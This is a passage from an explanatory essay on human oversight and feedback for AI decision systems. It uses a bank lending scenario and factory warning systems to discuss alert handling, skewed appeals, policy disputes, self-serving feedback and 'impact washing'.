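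The operators had to document how they handled each warning, to help with later warnings and to improve the system. When someone overrides an alarm, the repair team also needs to know why. Herrera and colleagues want institutions to record when a model's behaviour changes materially. The bank should link these records so that an auditor can trace a change in the formula back to the objections behind it and see which objections led to no change.

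**When does a person take over?** At the car manufacturer, every warning went to an operator, who had to inspect the machine. Testing produced so many false alarms that operators began to group warnings and deal with the urgent ones first. They could call in other specialists when a case was unclear. Reviewers at the bank would also be overloaded if every question went to them. The bank could answer simple questions automatically, send disputes about facts, such as Ana's, to someone who can check the records, and send objections to the policy to someone who can change it.

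**What time and skills do staff need?** At the pump company, data analysts could work out which readings had triggered a warning, but needed service technicians to tell them whether those readings indicated a fault. The analysts also met the software developers every week. Herrmann concludes that explaining an AI system's output often takes teamwork, and that managers have to set aside time for it during normal work. Staff also need training, and assurance that their managers will support them when they reject the output.

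When the pump company's staff understood why the AI system had flagged an unusual reading, they could add a rule about it to a separate, readable program. People could then inspect the rule and adjust its threshold, as they could with the bank's formula. The staff found this kind of update particularly useful.

These are practical suggestions more than tested results. For the car manufacturer, the study relied on company documents and four interviews, and Herrmann acknowledges that the recommended patterns lack empirical support. The concern about time and skills also applies outside factories. The systematic review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes a tension between the demand for human oversight and the limits of human attention and expertise. For example, a loan officer with two minutes per case could approve every update without being able to judge whether it was sound.

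### Whose feedback counts?

Even a well-run review, where every correction is right and nobody acts in bad faith, can improve a system for some people and not for others. In Herrera and colleagues' lending scenario, the system learns from accepted appeals. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 seasonal workers because their income is irregular, and 100 people back from parental leave because their recent income is low. Sixty of the seasonal workers appeal successfully, but only ten of the parents do. The system gets six times as many corrections about seasonal work, although the two errors were equally common.

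The same system would get almost no feedback about loans the bank should have refused, because people seldom appeal against getting a loan. Accepted appeals would therefore mostly teach it to be more lenient. Herrera and colleagues recognise that some people may not know how to express a concern, and they suggest standard questions and step-by-step guidance. These would help people who want to object, but to find the errors that nobody reports, the bank would also have to check a random sample of its decisions.

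Disagreements about policy raise a harder problem, because there may be no error to find. Suppose applicants want the bank to ignore missed payments, while savers, whose money it lends, want to keep the deduction of 20 points. The bank decides to use the average of all the comments it receives. Consider an applicant with Ana's finances who really did miss one payment:

| Comments from applicants | Comments from savers | New deduction | Score | Decision |
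|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 51 | Approve |
| 20 | 80 | 16 | 39 | Refuse |

Each group wants the same thing in both rows, so the decision depends entirely on how many people from each group write in. Collecting more comments would give the bank a more precise average, but it wouldn't justify basing the decision on that average. Asking about "human values" in general wouldn't help either, since according to the systematic review these depend on the situation and can contradict one another. Herrera and colleagues would refer such a dispute to people with a designated role in the institution, but that doesn't settle how those people should weigh the two groups.

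Counting opinions can't establish institutional duties either. The bank has to correct Ana's false record even if no other customer cares, and it may not discriminate against a group even if most customers approve. These duties limit what feedback may change. They can also conflict with what the institution wants, so it is risky to align a system with the values of "institutions or communities" as though an institution's wants and duties always agreed.

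People may also give feedback that benefits them at others' expense. The managers' fear about warning thresholds was only a suspicion, but it could happen. An operator who suppresses warnings has fewer inspections to do, but a breakdown would harm colleagues and customers. If the company judged the system by that operator's satisfaction, the change would look like better alignment. A loan officer who earns a commission on each loan could also report justified refusals as mistakes. To catch either problem, the organisation has to measure how an update affects people who didn't ask for it.

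Finally, people can take part without having any power. A bank could invite objections, answer each one politely and never change a decision. Herrera and colleagues warn of *impact washing*, in which an organisation shows favourable explanations while hiding harmful practices, and of systems that shift responsibility onto users without giving them a real remedy. Some of the measures they propose, such as the number of objections and the speed of referral, can look excellent even if the bank upholds every refusal. The share of errors that the bank corrects after an objection is more revealing, but a bank could score well on it by correcting individual files and leaving a faulty formula in place.

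Customers would have more influence if the bank committed in advance to what would trigger a review of the formula, who would decide and by when. It might promise to review the deduction for missed payments if staff overturned more than a certain share of the refusals that depended on it. The reviewers could still keep the deduction, but they would have to publish their reasons, which customers could also challenge.
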